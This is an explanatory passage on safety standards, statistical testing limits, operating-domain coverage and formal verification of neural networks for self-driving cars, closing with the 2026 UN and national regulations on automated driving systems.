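Four standards shape safety cases for self-driving vehicles. ISO 26262 requires a safety case argument, and in 2019 a working group at MISRA, which writes guidelines for automotive software, published advice on writing one. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) covers vehicles with high or full automation. The last column of the table gives an example proof that would fit under each standard.

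| Standard | What it covers | Role of the operating domain | A proof that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Developers rate a hazard partly by how often the vehicle is in situations where it matters | The code around the network never overflows |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned | Developers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard | Fog cannot push the steering past a limit |
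| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Developers work out which inputs the component has to handle | The output stays within its limits for all those inputs |
| UL 4600 | The autonomous product as a whole | The safety case covers the whole domain and what happens when the vehicle leaves it | The network, the vehicle and a monitor together avoid collisions |

None of the four requires a formal proof. ISO 26262 comes closest. It recommends formal verification for software with the two highest safety ratings, but developers may use other methods.

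Ghalan and colleagues note that all four standards assume engineers can list the ways a component may fail. Nobody can do this for a large network that turns pixels into steering commands. Rabe (2026) adds that ISO 21448 still has no explicit support for managing training data. In aviation, the European regulator has drawn up 72 objectives for approving systems that use machine learning, but Rabe finds no comprehensive solution that works across industries.

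More guidance exists for vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* covers design, testing and the time after release, but exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

### The distance that testing would need

The best-known argument for going beyond road tests is the distance they would require. Wachenfeld and Winner (2016), cited by Ghalan and colleagues, calculated that on an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, a developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate a lower rate at 5% significance.

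Over the test distance, cars exactly as safe as existing traffic would have ten fatal accidents on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, they would have four or fewer only 2.9% of the time, so four accidents would be significant evidence of an improvement. Five would not, because these cars would have five or fewer 6.7% of the time. Cars twice as safe would have five fatal accidents on average and only a 44% chance of passing the test.

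The required driving distance would be about 2 billion kilometres if no fatal accidents occurred, and shorter on roads where accidents are more common. Developers can also count minor collisions, which are more frequent, but a low rate of these doesn't establish a low rate of deaths.

Even 2 billion kilometres is a lot for one version of the software. According to the International Energy Agency, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 100,000 kilometres a year, together they would need more than eight years to cover 6.62 billion kilometres. The vehicles also belong to competing companies, whose software differs and would change during those years. Nidhi Kalra, co-author of a study of the problem at the research organisation RAND, told Automotive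 Fleet that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". The magazine lists mathematical modelling, simulation and scenario tests among the alternatives.

This argument shows that road tests alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that a proof can replace the missing kilometres. Suppose a proof rules out all rear-end collisions. All other accidents combined must still happen less than once per 662 million kilometres. The car is now more likely to pass the road test, but the test has to be just as long.

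Proofs are more useful for finding faults early. The check that found faults in the two crash-free highway networks took only a few hours per network, so a developer could repeat it after every retraining.

### More combinations than anyone can list

Koopman and Fratrik explain in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) why test engineers also struggle to choose what to test. A developer has to consider the operating domain, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, and the vehicle's own manoeuvres and faults. For every combination of these, the developer must either show that the vehicle can handle it or exclude it from the vehicle's intended use.

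Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because unlikely things happen frequently in a large fleet. With the figures above, an event that a car encounters once in a million kilometres would happen to the combined robotaxi fleet about 800 times a year.

The lists of conditions that could affect a self-driving vehicle include glare, icing, street festivals, draft animals, salt spray on a sensor and a tanker half full of liquid. They also include a bouncing drink can, because the vehicle might brake for it. Their compilers consider the lists almost certainly incomplete. Even twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, too many to test one by one.

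Bound propagation helps when an attribute varies continuously, since one calculation covers every strength of fog. It can't cover an attribute that nobody specified, and so far the studies have handled few attributes at once. Ghalan and colleagues certified fog and night separately, so none of their certificates covers a foggy night, and they leave combinations to future work. This gap is serious because a combination can be dangerous even after developers have dealt with each factor in it, as Koopman and Fratrik point out.

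Koopman and Fratrik note that a limited domain removes many items from the lists. A shuttle that drives one fixed route in daylight, for example, needs no entry for headlight glare. For such a vehicle, a proof could cover a larger share of the remaining items.

### A proof about the wrong model

Sceptics reply that a proof shows little about the car if the model it relies on is wrong. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance they wrote for the University of York, Khlaaf and Ryan raise a version of this objection to pointwise robustness, the property that slight changes to a given picture hardly change the network's output. They argue that the permitted change is arbitrary and that nobody can predict all future pictures, so they find it unclear which claim in a safety case such a result could support.

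They are more optimistic about systems with a precise mathematical specification, but don't count a vehicle's perception among them. No one can write down, as constraints on pixel values, what makes a picture show a pedestrian. The car-following network has a precise specification because a formula gives the permitted actions for every distance and speed, so a proof about it supports a much clearer claim than a proof about small changes to a picture. The fog certificates fall between the two because they use a clear limit on steering but only an approximate set of foggy pictures.

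The description of the operating domain can be wrong. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that every safety case should describe where the system will operate. They add that these descriptions depend on people's understanding of what varies, and that developers use them to plan data collection, testing and verification. If the description omits shiny walls, for example, the training data, the tests and the proof may all omit them too, in which case agreement between the tests and the proof is weaker evidence than it seems.

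Developers can collect evidence for a model, and the table suggests some for the assumptions in earlier case studies.

| Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The brakes have a guaranteed minimum strength | Brake tests with worn tyres, a full load and the most slippery surface in the domain |
| Laser readings follow from the geometry of the walls | Comparisons with scans from many real corridors, including shiny ones |
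| Blended pictures affect the steering as thinner fog does | The network's steering on pictures of real or simulated thin fog |
| The camera network's error rates stay the same | New pictures from other days and other roads in the domain |
| The car runs the verified network | A digital fingerprint of the network file and checks of the surrounding code |

A good proof makes testing easier by replacing a claim about rare accidents with claims about quantities that engineers can measure. Fatal accidents are too rare to measure before release, but an engineer can measure braking hundreds of times in a week. Such measurements are still finite samples, so they don't prove the claims.

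The last row of the table matters because ordinary programming errors can undo a proof. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace, an industrial bug-finding tool, on the code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in pictures. It found memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. In a demonstration program, one process could also change a live camera picture while another was still analysing it. Khlaaf and Ryan add that such tools barely exist for Python, a popular language for machine learning.

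### Small networks with few inputs

The networks in the case studies are small, and most have few inputs.

| Study | Network's input | Neurons | What the verifier checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nenchev and colleagues | Speeds and gap | 30 | One step of car-following |
| Prebet and colleagues | Positions and speeds of up to five cars | 32 and 512 | Permitted actions in car-following |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 21 laser rays in the main tests | 128 and 256 | Seven seconds around a corner |
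| Ghalan and colleagues | Camera picture, 7,056 values on the highway | 5,152 to 101,888 | Average steering change over a lap |

The largest steering network has almost as many neurons as its unverified teacher network, which has about 107,000. Whether a network can be verified therefore depends on the number of unknowns in the input and on whether the verifier has to track the car's state through the control loop, as well as on the number of neurons.

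A network in a robotaxi has a far broader task than any verified by the studies in the table. Companies seldom publish the sizes of their networks, so inputs and commands are a better basis for comparison. The simulated front camera delivers 640 by 480 pixels in three colours, or 921,600 values. The highway network receives less than 1% as many, and it only steers. A robotaxi combines data from many sensors and also has to brake, obey signals and give way to pedestrians.

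### Verifying a robot on a Lego road

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, show how much work even a small project takes. They built a track from Lego road plates and took 385 pictures from a small robot car. A network with 234,136 parameters learned to find the centre of the path in 112-by-112-pixel greyscale pictures. They wanted to prove that slight changes to the pixels would hardly move the estimated centre.

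They trained one version normally and another with an added penalty for breaking this property. The second version satisfied the property far more often in tests. They then tried to prove the property for both versions.

The tool α,β-CROWN, a winner of verification competitions, had to be modified before it could handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of a category. DNNV, a package that gives access to several verifiers, required outdated software, and only four of its verifiers could be installed. Two of these did not support the network's operations, one stopped with a generic error and one returned "unknown". All four attempts ended within five seconds, so they did not fail for lack of computing time.

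A third tool, NNV, did return bounds. When each normalised pixel value could change by up to 0.001, the bounds placed the horizontal position of the path anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107. With a change of up to 0.01, they covered the full width of the picture. The version trained with the penalty did no better. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input, but NNV could also return ranges this wide for an insensitive network if its bounds are loose.

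The network's design caused much of the trouble. It has only about 16,000 ReLU neurons, far fewer than the largest steering network of Ghalan and colleagues, but many tools cannot handle its max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, or its smooth output function. Its 12,544 pixels could also vary independently. Ghalan and colleagues avoided these problems by using only ReLU neurons, no max-pooling and one unknown per position.

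Bukhari and colleagues conclude that verification usually covers only small regions around available pictures, so it gives no real guarantee for new ones. They also report that installing the tools and converting the network and data to suitable formats took substantial effort. A company would need engineers who understand both training and verification, and would have to involve them before choosing the network's design.

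### What developers and regulators rely on instead

According to Ghalan and colleagues, developers mostly test their systems, fix the faults they find and test again. They rely heavily on simulation and collect the evidence in a safety case. Ghalan and colleagues cite two documents from the robotaxi company Waymo, one of which explains how it determines the "absence of unreasonable risk". Road data supplement the simulations, but the columnist Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the comparison with human drivers unsettled.

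Developers can also put simple rules around a network, like the highway shield that blocks unsafe actions. A proof about such a rule may be more useful than one about the network, because the rule is short and precise and doesn't change when developers retrain the network.

The new international rules allow proofs but do not require them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. An identical set of requirements falls under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's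 *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that this would take roughly one month.

Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the draft rules for the 1998 agreement, lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs about the forum's March session, the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore include a proof in the safety case, and an assessor would have to judge the proof's assumptions.

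This assessment includes the operating domain, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers alongside performance in normal, critical and failure situations. An April 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), covers how the domain's attributes and their values are linked. For instance, the highest permitted speed might be 130 km/h on a dry road and 80 km/h on a wet one. The distance formulas in the highway proof could help engineers choose such combinations of speed and road condition.

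A proposal from June, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain. This documentation would also help an assessor judge a proof that uses simulated images.

National and regional rules differ in form:

- **European Union:** The type-approval rules on EUR-Lex set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results.
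- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its yardstick.
- **United States:** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. In October 2026, the federal road safety agency NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group whose potential chapters, listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include safety cases and verification.
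- **China:** A mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, also described on GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The UN rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs lists candidate changes for their next phase, including further work on how manufacturers should generate evidence for a safety case and how assessors should test whether the case is suitable.
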